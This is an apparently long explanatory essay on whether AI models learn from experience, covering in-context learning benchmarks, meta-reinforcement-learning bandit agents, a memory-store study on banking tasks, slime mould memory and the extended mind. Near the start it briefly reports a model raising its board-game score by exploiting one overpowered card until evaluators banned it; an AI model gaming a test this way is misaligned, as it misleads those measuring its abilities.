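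Those figures understate what the models learned, because a solution had to meet every item on a checklist that averaged about 17 items. In one task, Gemini 3 Pro read the manual for an invented drone-delivery system. It correctly refused to use a function that the manual did not contain but left out a required request for airspace, so it failed the whole task. The models had particular trouble with tasks that required working out laws from data or acting in simulated environments, solving only about 11.8 per cent of them. This low score matters for the narrow reading, because finding a rule is better evidence of learning than applying one from a manual.

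More recent models are better at learning from practice. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* has models play an obscure board game repeatedly and scores them on 21 objectives. In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported little sign of learning. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 5 more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models gained 2 or 3. GPT-6 Astra scored above the median human on average, though at first this was partly because it exploited one powerful card, which Epoch AI then banned.

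However, the game does not fit in one context window. The software repeatedly replaces the history with a summary, and the models have to keep notes to be sure of retaining particular details. Because the models had notes, their gains don't show how much they could learn from context alone.

### What limits learning in context

A context window has a fixed size, so when a conversation outgrows it, the software must drop or summarise part of the conversation. If a user has mentioned their sister's move to Turin and the summary leaves it out, the model can no longer use that fact, even in the same conversation. When the conversation ends, everything the model learned from it is lost unless someone has stored it elsewhere.

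Long contexts also cause problems before they are full. In one test, a model has to reproduce a particular one of eight very similar items in a long conversation. GPT-5.5 scored 74 per cent, according to a tally by Mikhail Doroshenko in April 2026. On CL-bench, the success rate of Claude Opus 4.5 fell by more than 20 points between the shortest and longest inputs. Keeping more history can even lower a model's score. On the board game, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when the software compacted its history at 250,000 tokens than when it let the history grow to nearly the full window. Claude Fable 5 was the exception, scoring 11.9 points lower with the earlier compaction.

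The order of items in the context can also matter. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists a test of whether 27 models change their choice between two options when the options swap places. Even the most consistent model changed 19.8 per cent of its choices. By contrast, de Wynter found that shuffling the examples made little difference when there were many.

People are also sensitive to order, so this sensitivity does not disqualify a learner. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (2024) compares in-context learning to the quick way people learn simple rules, which works better when related examples are grouped together. It compares weight updates to slower learning by trial and error, which works better when examples are mixed. Animals also have limited memory spans and interference between similar memories. These weaknesses limit how much a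 model can learn from a conversation, but the learning is still real.

### Can a frozen model keep building knowledge?

Steven Byrnes sets a higher standard. He accepts that in-context learning can imitate a few steps of weight updates, citing von Oswald's result. But he denies that a model trained by imitation and then frozen can keep building new knowledge as a continual learner does. By "knowledge" he means new ways of understanding the world, not just new information. His main examples of continual learners are AlphaZero, which became an expert at board games by playing against itself, and a person who spends twenty years in a new career.

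Byrnes uses a thought experiment in which a network learns the video game Breakout from scratch over a million updates to its weights, while a transformer trains to predict the network's moves. Developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it continue on its own. To keep imitating the network, the transformer would have to reproduce in its activations what a million further updates would do to the network's weights. An ideal imitator that could consider every possible program would find the learning algorithm itself and run it. Training a real transformer can only produce the closest imitation a transformer is capable of, and Byrnes sees no reason to expect that transformer to contain a complete, different learning algorithm. He thinks a language model can imitate a person before or after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but not the process of learning it.

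This is compatible with Cotter and Conwell's theorem, which does not guarantee that training will find a suitable network or that such a network will be a practical size. Byrnes also says that letting the model write thousands of reasoning steps would not change his argument.

One commenter objected that a model could record new facts in a database and look them up later. If it filled the database with the contents of a thousand unwritten textbooks, the commenter argued, it would seem arbitrary to deny that it was still learning. Byrnes replied that this was not what he meant by "real" continual learning, and that he had no opinion on whether to call it continual learning at all. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but Byrnes also has a substantive reason for his distinction. He doubts that any set of notes could turn a 15-year-old into a world expert without the twenty years of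 learning.

Another commenter suggested that a model could learn something in context and then train on the results, so it no longer needed the context. Byrnes answered that the training program would then be doing the continual learning, which is a fair reply and supports his view that frozen weights are the obstacle. A further reply was that a frozen copy of a continual learner would keep any real understanding the learner had gained. Byrnes's complaint might then be about how well current models understand things, not about whether they are frozen. That seems right about what a model can understand at a given moment, but a frozen copy might still be unable to learn the next subject.

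The most doubtful part of Byrnes's case is his prediction, offered as an opinion, that a model given a textbook on a wholly unfamiliar science could not understand, criticise and extend the field. The models tested on CL-bench could already use some invented laws and languages, and the gains on the board game rose from almost nothing to several objectives within months. Neither test comes close to building a science over decades, so his larger claim remains open. But that claim concerns how far learning can go. A sea slug learns from experience though it could never become an expert, and the lifetime-learning criterion does not require a cognitive system to found a science.

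### One conversation as a lifetime

If the individual is a conversation, the broad reading is easy to meet. When a model copies a name or recognises that a task calls for Italian, its later behaviour depends on earlier input. Even the model's behaviour in the experiment with random labels qualifies, because the examples improved its answers by showing the format. The change can still count as learning although it disappears with the conversation, since an animal's learning also ends when it dies.

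The narrow reading excludes many of these cases. A model that identifies Italian has not acquired a new rule, and a model that gives the same answers whatever the labels has not learned from the labels. But the narrow reading does not exclude the case of flipped labels. Training had made the model likely to call hateful text "hate", the examples in the conversation reversed the labels, and the model applied the new label to texts it had not seen. The label was arbitrary, like the word that Romanes's dog learned to wait for, so the model's training alone cannot explain the response.

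When a model picks up a reversed or invented rule during a conversation, it learns in the narrow sense too. One could argue that it is only following an old rule, to continue whatever pattern the examples set, but by the same reasoning a conditioned dog has not learned either. However, this learning has to be shown for each model and task. When de Wynter's models had to calculate a vending machine's balance, extra examples made almost no difference, so those conversations give no evidence that the models picked up a new rule.

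## Do reinforcement learning agents that adapt within a task qualify?

In most tests of in-context learning, someone else chooses the examples and supplies the right answers, whereas an animal usually has to find out for itself what works. Reinforcement learning puts a program in a position similar to the animal's. The program, called an agent, receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a number called the reward. It is trained to maximize its total reward over time, but nobody tells it which action would have been best.

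Ordinary reinforcement learning stores what the agent finds out in its weights, and it is slow. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, calculated that a program of the time needed the equivalent of nearly 40 days of non-stop play to master one Atari video game, which a person could master in two hours. They blamed the program's lack of prior knowledge. Their remedy was a form of meta-learning in which both the slow outer process and the fast inner one are reinforcement learning:

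1. The training program picks a task at random from a large family, such as a maze with its goal in a random place.
2. The network attempts the task several times. Its inputs include its last action and the last reward, and its state carries over from one attempt to the next.
3. The program adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over all the attempts. It then clears the state and picks another task.

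Because the total reward covers every attempt, exploring early helps the network increase it. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey, points out that nobody has to program this exploration explicitly. After training, the developers freeze the weights and give the network new tasks.

### A two-armed bandit

The standard small test is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". The agent repeatedly chooses between two or more levers, called arms, without knowing how much reward each one tends to give.

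A very simple agent could keep an estimate of the reward from each of two arms, left and right, with both estimates starting at 0.5. After each pull, it moves the estimate for that arm halfway towards the reward it received. It pulls the arm with the higher estimate, or the left arm if the estimates are equal. Suppose the right arm gives a reward of 1 and the left arm gives 0 for the first four pulls, and then the rewards swap.

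| Pull | Arm | Reward | Left estimate afterwards | Right estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Right | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | Right | 1 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| 4 | Right | 1 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| 5 | Right | 0 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 6 | Right | 0 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 7 | Left | 1 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| 8 | Left | 1 | 0.81 | 0.23 |

The agent tries both arms, settles on the right arm, and returns to the left after two disappointing pulls. Only its two estimates change, while the rules for updating them and for choosing an arm stay fixed, like a network's frozen weights.

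Something in a trained network's activations must serve as its estimates, though nothing there is labelled as such. Wang and Kurth-Nelson (2018) examined a network with frozen weights on a task in which either the left or the right target brought a reward, and the rewarded target sometimes switched. At the start of each trial, the network's activity fell into one of two clusters, depending on which target was currently rewarded. After a trial that revealed a switch, the activity jumped to the other cluster.

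### Experiments with frozen weights

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained a recurrent network of 48 units on 20,000 two-armed bandits. Each arm's chance of giving a reward was a random number between 0 and 1, and the network had 100 pulls on each bandit. They then froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new bandits. It lost less reward than two standard hand-designed bandit algorithms, but more than the optimal method. A version trained without reward among its inputs performed at chance, so the network's improvement depended on the results of its own pulls.

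Another of their bandits had 11 arms, one of which gave a reward of 5 and nine of which gave 1. The last arm gave at most 1, but the exact amount revealed which arm gave 5. On the first of five pulls, this informative arm gave 0.55 on average, while a random choice among the others gave 1.4. The trained network gave up some immediate reward for information it could use later, pulling the informative arm first and then the best arm four times, for an average total of 20.55.

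Duan and colleagues found similar results with up to 50 arms. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, their network collected an average total reward of 83.5, compared with 82.8 for a close approximation to the optimal method and 49.9 for random choices. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network collected 438.9 and the approximation 463.7. A network of the same design closed this gap when they trained it to imitate the approximation, so the shortfall came from the training procedure, not from a limit on what frozen weights can do.

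The networks can also adjust how fast they learn, whereas the simple agent in the table always moves its estimate halfway. Wang and Kurth-Nelson tested a network on a bandit that alternated between stable periods and periods when the payoffs kept changing. Like people doing the same task, the network gave recent rewards more influence when the payoffs were changing quickly. This is close to what the narrow reading requires, since experience changed how the network responded to further experience.

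The 2016 experiments included a version of the problem that Harlow gave his monkeys. Each network chose between two pictures it had never seen, only one of which brought a reward. From the second trial on, successful networks always picked the rewarded picture, whichever one they had tried first. Only 43 per cent of training runs with the best design reached this level, so the training method doesn't reliably produce networks that can do this.

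### Mazes, invented physics and robots

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer to imitate learning. They recorded the complete histories of ordinary reinforcement learning programs as they improved on thousands of tasks, and trained the transformer to predict each program's next action from its history so far. In one test, the transformer, with its weights frozen, had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door in a room of 81 squares. It became nearly optimal by trial and error, although its training had covered fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible combinations of key and door positions. A transformer trained only on expert play mostly failed to improve, because its training data contained no examples of learning.

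This resembles Byrnes's thought experiment about a transformer that imitates a network learning Breakout. Here the transformer did learn a way of improving, which he doubted would happen. But these tasks mainly required it to find and remember a few locations, which is far less than the open-ended growth of understanding he had in mind.

DeepMind's *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) used a much larger family of tasks, set in a simulated three-dimensional world with hidden rules. A rule might be that when a yellow sphere touches a black cube, both vanish and a purple cube appears. The agent, AdA, kept its memory between attempts at the same task, which lasted 10 to 40 seconds each. On one task it tried combinations of objects, sometimes reaching a dead end, until it found the right one, and it repeated the solution faster on later attempts. It improved with practice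 on more than 80 per cent of 1,000 new tasks. On another 30 hand-designed tasks, its median score rose at least as steeply as that of human players, although the players complained of lag.

More recently, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) did this with robots. In *LocoFormer*, they trained one transformer to control many randomly generated simulated robots, then tested it in simulation on ten commercial and research robots it had not been trained on. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal, it averaged 0.96 immediately and 0.98 after five seconds of practice. On a two-legged robot with no ankles, practice raised the score from 0.87 to 0.96. The same frozen network also controlled real robots. When the researchers locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it kept walking on the other three legs, and after a fall it could do better on the next attempt. The network's inputs are the robot's past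 states and actions but not rewards, so it adapts to how its movements affect the body.

A language model can do something similar without special training. *In-Context Iterative Policy Improvement for Dynamic Manipulation* (Van der Merwe and Jha, 2025) tested this with a robot that struck a billiard ball towards a target. After each miss, the model received the error and proposed a change to the strike. The average final miss was about 17 pixels in the camera image, half that of a simpler method. But the model's prompt also contained 20 examples of good corrections from similar strikes, so it did not rely only on its own experience.

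Some newer robots fall partly outside this category. The agents in *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026) and *Learning from Physical Experience* (2026) write down lessons from their attempts, which raises the separate question of stored notes. *RoboTTT* (2026) describes a robot controller that isn't frozen, because some of its weights keep changing during use.

### Is the reward doing the teaching?

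These agents are stronger candidates for learning than a model given examples in a prompt. The bandit player gets evidence about an arm only by pulling it, and the outcome changes its later choices. Dretske's rat came to press the lever in much the same way. The bandit player also meets all four conditions that help distinguish learning from other changes, including dependence on outcomes, which the conversation about Turin lacked.

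An agent that receives rewards and improves doesn't necessarily qualify, because it may not be learning from the rewards. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave language models their own earlier attempts at programming problems and text-based science tasks, each with its score. The models did better than when they made each attempt independently. But they improved almost as much when the researchers reversed the scores, so that the best attempts had the worst marks. Using random scores or no scores also made little difference.

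A second experiment kept the earlier attempts the same and changed only the scores, testing six small or mid-sized models on 60 problems each. True scores gave better results than reversed scores, random scores and no earlier attempts in only 14 of the 360 combinations of model and problem. In another 133, the models improved, but false scores worked at least as well. Seeing an attempt mainly made a model more likely to repeat it, whether it was good or bad.

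Removing the reward reduced Wang and colleagues' bandit player to chance but barely affected these language models. Both have frozen weights, so the difference lies in what training prepared them to do with a reward. The language models' behaviour still changed through experience, which satisfies the broad reading, but they were not learning from consequences. Larger models, or models that first write down what went wrong, may do better.

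### Learning, or working out which task this is?

A critic can accept all this and still deny that the bandit player learns. Suppose its training included only two kinds of bandit: in one, the left arm pays 90 per cent of the time and the right arm 10 per cent, and in the other, the reverse. An ideal player starts by giving each a probability of 0.5. If it pulls the left arm and gets nothing, the probability that the left arm is the better one becomes

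(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.1

and it switches to the right arm. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that a network trained to perfection in this way would imitate the ideal player for its family of tasks. Duan and colleagues themselves describe their agent as acting on a belief about which task it is in. On this view, training did all the learning, and the agent only infers which of the familiar possibilities is the real one.

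The objection has some force when there are only two possibilities, because the case is much like recognising that a prompt calls for Italian. It is less convincing when each arm's chance of paying can be any number between 0 and 1. Somebody who tosses a bent coin 100 times to estimate how often it lands heads is also making an inference over a fixed family of possibilities, and we'd ordinarily say that they have learned something about the coin. Although the weights may contain the family, the agent has to pull this particular arm to find out that it pays 70 per cent of the time. Inference and learning therefore aren't exclusive, and it is more useful to ask how the agent copes when the truth lies outside the family.

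An agent that adapts within a task can do badly when the task differs from those it trained on. Suppose an agent has trained only on bandits with two linked arms, whose chances of giving a reward add up to 100 per cent. It is then tested on a bandit whose left arm gives a reward 70 per cent of the time and whose right arm does so 90 per cent of the time. If it pulls the left arm first and finds that it usually gives a reward, it may infer from its training that the right arm does so only 30 per cent of the time. If it never tries the right arm, it will miss about 20 rewards in 100 pulls. Wang and colleagues found that training on linked arms made their networks worse at bandits with independent arms, but that training on easier linked bandits carried over well to harder ones.

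Other agents can adapt to conditions somewhat further from their training. In one of Laskin and colleagues' tests, the best of ten arms was nearly always odd-numbered during training and nearly always even-numbered afterwards. Their transformer did almost as well as the algorithm it had imitated, while a network trained by Duan's method did worse. LocoFormer coped with a locked knee, which its training had not included. Liu and colleagues also doubled the range of physical variation used in training, and simulated robots stayed upright for longer when the network had more time to adapt. However, AdA failed a task that people solved, in which it had to use one object as a tool to move another, something extremely rare in its training.

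Success on new tasks does not settle whether an agent meets the criterion. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, argue that an agent can score well on average on new tasks yet fail to recover when a task changes partway through. Old experience may then mislead it, as the high estimate for the right arm did in the table, and the agent has to work out which of its evidence is out of date. They recommend measuring how quickly an agent recovers from a change. This is also a better test for the lifetime criterion, because an agent that only has a good all-purpose strategy would have nothing to revise.

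### Is animal conditioning different in kind?

Animals evolved to learn some things more easily than others. Rats, for example, readily associate a taste with a later illness. A rat in a conditioning experiment is therefore also drawing on a set of possibilities that it did not choose, so disqualifying the bandit player on these grounds would mean disqualifying the rat too.

A more obvious difference is that conditioning is supposed to change the connections between neurons, whereas the agent's weights stay fixed. Wang and Kurth-Nelson question whether conditioning always does this. In their theory, dopamine, a chemical that signals unexpected rewards, slowly adjusts the connections in a network centred on the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Once trained, that network can learn quickly within a task through its activity, without changing its connections each time. They compared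 their artificial network with recordings from monkeys that chose between two targets for juice. Individual units in the network and individual neurons in the monkeys carried information about the last choice, the last reward and the current value of the options.

They also simulated an experiment on rats, in which blocking dopamine when a lever delivered food reduced the animals' preference for that lever. The usual explanation is that dopamine changed the connections between neurons. The network showed the same shift in preference with its weights frozen, because the altered signal changed its activity instead. This shows that the theory could be true, but a different mechanism could produce the same behaviour. If the theory is true, a monkey that picks the right object on its second try learns in the same way as the network.

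Even so, Harlow's monkeys became better at the whole type of problem during their own lives, whereas the frozen network makes that kind of improvement only in training. Afterwards, the experimenters clear its state at the end of each task, so it starts its thousandth bandit exactly as it started its first. The monkeys can therefore learn much more over a lifetime. But that doesn't make what happens within a task a different kind of process, and the criterion doesn't specify how much an individual has to learn.

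### Does anything matter to the agent?

A defender of basal cognition could concede that the agent learns and still deny that its learning is cognitive. Lyon's toolkit of cognitive capacities includes valence, which an organism exercises when it gives its surroundings a value "relative to its own current state". Food, for example, is worth more to a starving cell than to a well-fed one. Lyon's definition also ties cognition to survival, so on this account experience matters to a bacterium because the bacterium has to keep itself alive.

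The agents' rewards look arbitrary by comparison. In Duan and colleagues' maze, the agent gained 1 for reaching the target and lost 0.001 for hitting a wall and 0.04 for each step. In training, LocoFormer received rewards for following commands and penalties for jerky movements and motor strain. The designers chose these quantities to get the behaviour they wanted. An agent that loses every pull on a bandit task is no worse off afterwards and will run just as well on the next one.

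One reply is that organisms don't choose their values either. *E. coli* inherited its attraction to amino acids, and a rat inherited its taste for sweet things. It also doesn't seem to matter that the designers had their own purposes. People bred retrievers to enjoy fetching because hunters wanted birds brought back, and no one thinks this makes a retriever's learning less cognitive. Once the agent is in use, its values are also at least partly internal. LocoFormer receives no reward at that stage, so whatever makes it favour staying upright is built into its weights. Lyon similarly locates a bacterium's valence in the workings of the cell, such as the processes that control its swimming, rather than in a separate organ.

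This reply answers the complaint about who set the values, but not the point about survival. A retriever has to eat, and its ancestors' likes and dislikes helped keep them alive. The bandit player's rewards have never had anything to do with its continued existence, which depends on whether somebody keeps the file. Designers could narrow the gap by giving a robot more reward for reaching a charger when its battery is low. The robot would then have values relative to its own state, in Lyon's sense, though a technician could still rescue it whenever it failed.

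It is harder to explain why survival should bear on whether a particular instance of learning is cognitive. A rat will learn to press a lever for saccharin, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. Saccharin does not help keep the rat alive, but pressing for it is as good a case of learning as pressing for sugar. A defender of the survival condition can answer that the rat likes sweetness because sugar fed its ancestors, and that the rat must still feed itself. The condition then concerns what kind of thing the learner is, so an agent could not meet it by learning better. Those who accept Lyon's definition have a reason to impose this condition. Shettleworth's definition does not mention survival, so it gives no such reason to someone who extends it beyond animals.

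## Do stored notes and retrieved memories count as learning?

A frozen network loses what it learned through its state when that state is cleared, but written notes can last longer. Software can save what a model writes about one conversation and supply it in later ones. An agent with such notes can act differently in March because of a mistake it made in January, which looks like learning from experience. However, a different model could read the same notes just as well, so it is not obvious what has done the learning.

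### From one conversation to the next

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) describe such a memory system, Spark, in *Learning on the Job*. Their employer, The Memory Company, makes Spark. Suppose a bank uses an agent, and a customer who travels a lot wants a credit card with no annual fee.

1. The customer's first message reaches the agent with a reminder to check past experience. The agent writes a search query, such as "best card with no annual fee for a frequent traveller".
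2. The store returns the notes that match the query best, and the software adds their text to the context window. This time there are none, so the agent relies on the bank's policy documents and applies for a card.
3. After the conversation ends, feedback arrives. It was the wrong card.
4. The same model gets one more turn, with the conversation and the feedback in its context, and writes a note: when a frequent traveller refuses an annual fee, do not apply for this card. It also writes the question that a future agent would probably ask when it needed this advice, which helps the store to match the note to later searches.
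5. The conversation's state disappears. A week later, another customer makes a similar request, and a new instance searches the store, finds the note and avoids that card.

The last step is ordinary in-context learning. The store adds a way for one instance to leave information in the context of another.

Spark shares its notes among all the agents connected to a store, regardless of model or user. It also merges duplicates, removes outdated notes and combines related ones into new notes that no agent wrote. Claude's notes about a user's preferences are a simpler, private version of the same thing.

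### Results on 97 banking tasks

Tablan and colleagues tested Spark on tasks in which another model plays a bank customer and the agent makes changes in the bank's database. An attempt succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. The agent has to search about 700 policy documents to find the bank's rules, and even leading models succeed only about a quarter of the time.

The agent attempted 97 tasks four times each, under three conditions. In the no-memory condition, it could search the policy documents but kept nothing between attempts. In the "experience" condition, it found out after each conversation only whether it had succeeded, so after a failure it could record what to avoid but not what to do. In the "instruction" condition, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. The memory store started empty, and the agent attempted every task once before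 repeating any.

The researchers used Mistral Large, which organisations can run on their own machines, and Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model. They did not test Claude Sonnet 5 in the experience condition because of the cost. They also froze the finished instruction stores and had each model work from the other's notes without adding its own.

| Model and notes | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Successes repeated on the next attempt |
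|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no notes | 6.4% | 13 | 61% |
| Mistral, own notes from experience | 10.3% | 16 | 88% |
| Mistral, own notes from instruction | 17.0% | 32 | 65% |
| Mistral, Claude's notes | 28.9% | 51 | 65% |
| Claude, no notes | 24.8% | 40 | 70% |
| Claude, own notes from instruction | 39.7% | 62 | 83% |
| Claude, Mistral's notes | 31.4% | 46 | 78% |

The clearest sign of learning is the change from one attempt to the next. Without notes, Mistral solved 6, 7, 5 and 7 tasks in its four rounds of attempts. With notes from experience it solved 5, 8, 13 and 14, and with notes from instruction it solved 9, 18, 16 and 23. Claude went from 26 to 48 with notes from instruction. Only the stored notes carried over between attempts, so they must account for the improvement.

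The last column measures retention. A model without notes also repeats many of its successes, because some tasks are easy for it, so the baseline for experience's 88 per cent is the 61 per cent achieved without notes. The 88 per cent also comes from only 26 cases. Instruction hardly improved Mistral's retention, probably because the correct answers let it solve harder tasks that it could not solve reliably.

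Mistral did better with Claude's notes than with its own. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the 17 per cent includes a first round in which Mistral's store started empty. By its fourth round, Mistral succeeded on 24 per cent of tasks with its own notes, compared with 29 per cent with Claude's. Claude also gained from Mistral's notes, though less than from its own. But Tablan and colleagues cite earlier work in which one model's notes made another perform worse than it did without notes, because they included shortcuts that suited only the model that wrote them.

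### Lessons or stored answers?

Since each task came up four times, the store might have been just a list of answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the customer's words varied between attempts, so the agent had to recognise that a note applied. They also argue that a list of answers would not have helped a different model.

The point about recognition is fair, but the one about transfer is weak, because anyone who can read a list of answers can use it, and the notes in the instruction condition were quite close to such a list. After a failure, the model had to copy the correct actions into its note word for word, and the software rejected the note if it left out anything essential. The model itself mainly added a description of the situation in which those actions were right. Claude may have written better descriptions than Mistral, which would help explain why Mistral did so well with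 Claude's notes.

By the time the agent reached the last tasks in the first round, the store already held lessons from most of the others. Yet the agent succeeded on first attempts about as often with memory as without it. So it was learning how to handle particular requests, and its notes transferred to new conversations about them, but the study gives no evidence that the notes made it better at new bank tasks. Tablan and colleagues suggest that each task depended on its own rule, which would have left little to carry over.

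Although its effect was smaller, the experience condition is better evidence of learning because nobody gave the agent the answers. It acted, found out whether the action had worked, and behaved differently the next time, much as Dretske's rat did. In this condition, Mistral solved five tasks that it had never solved without notes.

### The slime mould's trail

An organism can also keep a record of its past outside its body. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single large cell, leaves a trail of non-living slime as it forages. In *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial "memory" to navigate in complex environments*, Reid, Latty and colleagues (2012) gave 40 slime moulds a choice between two branches of a Y-shaped track with the same food at both ends. One branch had slime on it, and 39 of the 40 took the other. When both branches had slime, the slime moulds used either one, so the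 slime discouraged them without stopping them.

The researchers then put sugar behind a U-shaped barrier. The sugar spread through the jelly underneath, so a slime mould that headed straight for it would reach a dead end. On clean jelly, 23 out of 24 slime moulds reached the sugar within 120 hours. On jelly that other slime moulds had already covered with slime, where a new trail did not stand out, only 8 out of 24 did. The slime moulds on coated jelly also spent almost ten times as long on ground they had already explored. Without the barrier, the coating made no detectable difference, so it had not simply slowed them down or hidden the sugar.

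Sims and Kiverstein (2021) argue in *Externalized memory in slime mould and the extended (non-neuronal) mind* that the trail is a spatial memory and that the slime mould's cognition extends into its surroundings. The trail resembles an agent's notes in an important respect: an individual leaves a mark outside itself and later acts differently because of it. If an experimenter hides the trail or removes the notes, the benefit disappears.

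But a slime mould leaves slime wherever it goes, whether or not it finds food there. For this reason Matthew Sims, one of the two philosophers, later argued in *Slime Mould and Philosophy* (2024) that the trail is a memory but not the result of learning. The content of the agent's notes, however, depends on how its actions turned out, so on this point the agent has a better claim than the slime mould to be a learner.

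In other ways the slime mould has the better claim. It makes its trail and responds to it without help, whereas the agent needs software to store, search and sometimes rewrite its notes. The slime mould can also learn without the trail. *Thoughts from the forest floor* (Reid, 2023) reviews experiments in which slime moulds had to cross a bridge containing bitter quinine to reach food. Over five days they became less reluctant to cross, through some change inside the cell. A model with frozen weights has no comparable internal place to store information from a conversation after it ends.

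### Whose memory is it?

In the test with the Y-shaped track, the slime came from a separate culture of the same laboratory stock, so the 39 slime moulds were avoiding ground that another slime mould had explored. It is unclear whose memory they were using.

According to Ric Sims in *Traces of thinking*, Matthew Sims and Kiverstein hold that a slime mould's trail is its own memory if it comes back and uses the trail. If a different slime mould uses it, they hold that the memory belongs to the two of them as a joint system. Ric Sims objects that two slime moulds do not become a single system just because one happens to come across the other's trail. They have no common goal and may be competing for the same food. He contrasts them with termites, which evolved to build a shared nest by responding to chemicals that other termites leave behind. He would rather treat the trail as a sign that guides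 whichever slime mould finds it than call it a memory.

In *Memories without brains*, Matthew Sims attributes a memory to whoever uses it. He accepts that an individual can then have a memory without having learned anything, and compares this to people following manuals that others have written. This can also happen with internal memories. When a slime mould that had got used to salt fused with one that had not, the second still tolerated salt after they separated. So we cannot tell whose experience produced a memory just from where it is stored.

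In the banking study, one model similarly made use of another's experience. On two of the 97 tasks, neither model ever succeeded without notes or with its own notes, and Claude also failed with Mistral's. With Claude's notes, Mistral succeeded on three out of four attempts at each task. Presumably Claude had failed, received the correct actions and written them down, and Mistral was then able to use notes that had not helped Claude succeed.

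Mistral with Claude's notes therefore fails the lifetime-learning criterion, at least as far as those notes are concerned, because they record Claude's experience rather than its own. It is like Dennett's Gregorian creature reading a warning sign. Mistral also could not add to the notes, so neither they nor its weights changed while it worked.

Whether Mistral learns when it uses its own notes depends on what counts as the individual. The instance that made the mistake ended after writing a note, and a different instance later did better, so no single instance improved. If the individual is the agent, meaning the model together with its store of notes, then the same individual failed, recorded why and later succeeded.

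Two models that both read and write a company's store of notes are more plausibly a joint learner than two slime moulds are. Like termites, they work towards a common goal, and the store exists so that each can use what the other has found out. The joint system would then be the individual that learns, and it would meet the criterion even when one model writes a note and the other acts on it. But this doesn't make either model a learner by itself.

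### Is the store part of the learner?

The best-known justification for counting the store as part of the agent comes from Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and uses a notebook to record whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, while Inga recalls it from memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. If they are right, he presumably acquired that belief when he wrote the address down, so writing in the notebook was a way of learning it.

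Not every written record qualifies. Otto's notebook does because he always has it with him, can consult it easily, and trusts what he finds there. He also accepted the information at some earlier time, although Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this condition is necessary. Mistral's own notes meet these conditions fairly well. They were available in every conversation, and the agent's instructions required it to follow a verified rule or explain why the rule did not apply. But the agent had to choose to search, and the policy documents took precedence over the notes if they conflicted.

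Claude's notes do not meet the last condition because Mistral had not accepted any of them beforehand, yet they helped Mistral more than its own notes did. Stored notes can therefore greatly improve an agent's performance without being part of the agent. Showing that the agent has learned also requires showing that its own experience produced the notes.

That requirement helps with a standard objection to the extended mind, that it has no obvious stopping point. If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, the whole internet might be part of the mind of anyone with a phone. Ric Sims answers that an outside record counts only if it changes in step with what the individual does. The dot on a phone's map meets this condition because it moves as a visitor walks to a museum, while a web page with the museum's address stays the same. By this test, the 700 policy documents are not part of the bank's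 agent, because nothing it does alters them. The agent's notes are a better candidate, because they change with its successes and failures.

A critic can still object that looking up a note doesn't change the reader's abilities. Mistral's weights are the same after four rounds as before the first, and without the store it would again solve only about six of the 97 tasks. Hoel describes language models as mimicking learning through external memory. That description fits this case better than it fits a conversation, because the record here is separate from the model.

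The objection is correct about the model. It applies to the agent as a whole only if the store is not part of the agent, which is the point in dispute. Otto cannot find the museum without his notebook, but Inga could not find it either if her memory were damaged, and nobody would conclude that she had never learned the way. The agent with its store went from solving 5 tasks to solving 14 by drawing on its own successes and failures, so its ability to do those tasks did change.

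Someone who keeps a list of good answers to particular customers has learned something, but much less than someone who has come to understand banking. The first-round results suggest that the agent was closer to the person with the list, which fits Byrnes's doubt that notes can replace years of learning. Developers could train the model on its notes, which would put the lessons in its weights, but that alone would not turn a list of answers into an understanding of banking.

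## What changes when a deployed network keeps updating its weights?

The bank's agent got better at its job while its model stayed the same. Learning could also outlast a conversation if the model's weights kept changing during use, and frozen weights would then no longer be an obstacle. Engineers call this continual learning if the network keeps its earlier knowledge as it learns more. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* uses the term more loosely, for any deployed system that makes lasting improvements from its own experience, whether through stored memory, revised instructions or new weights. Most developers avoid changing the weights after deployment, for reasons that also limit what a system can gain from such changes.

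### Why developers freeze weights

The main technical reason is catastrophic forgetting, which can happen even in a network with two weights. Suppose the network multiplies its two inputs by weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and adds the results. In task A, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the correct output is 1. Training has set the weights to 1 and 0, which produce the correct output. The developers now train the network on task B, where both inputs are 1 and the correct output is 3.

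1. The network outputs 1, so its squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4.
2. Both inputs are 1, so the slope of the error is the same for both weights: 2 × (1 − 3) × 1 = −4.
3. With η set to 0.25, each weight rises by 1. The weights are now 2 and 1, and the network correctly outputs 3.
4. In task A, the network now outputs 2 instead of 1.

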